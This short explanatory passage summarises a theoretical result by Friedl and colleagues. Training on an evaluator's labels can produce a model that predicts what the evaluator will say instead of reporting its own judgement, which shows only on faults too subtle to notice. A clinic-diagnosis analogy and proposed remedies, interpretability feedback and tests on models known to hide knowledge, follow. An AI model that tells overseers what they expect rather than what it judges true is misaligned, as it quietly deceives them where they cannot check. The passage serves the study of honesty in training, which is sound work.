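Different policies can behave identically in training. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If the engineer labels every training example correctly, a model that reports its own judgement and a model that predicts the engineer's label get the same reward. The two models differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training does not favour any one of several equally capable models, it may produce the one that predicts the evaluator, even when the evaluator made no mistakes in training. If the evaluator did make mistakes that the model could learn to predict, every sufficiently capable model will predict the evaluator.

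The same can happen to a clinic's adviser if the recorded outcome is a doctor's diagnosis. The adviser may learn to predict what the doctor will write down rather than whether the patient has the disease, and it would still score well on a test against the same records. Where a more reliable method exists, such as a biopsy, using it to check a random sample of cases would reveal the difference.

The impossibility result means that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't measure how often such training fails. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to provide feedback on honesty. They also suggest testing knowledge-elicitation methods on models that are known to hide knowledge.
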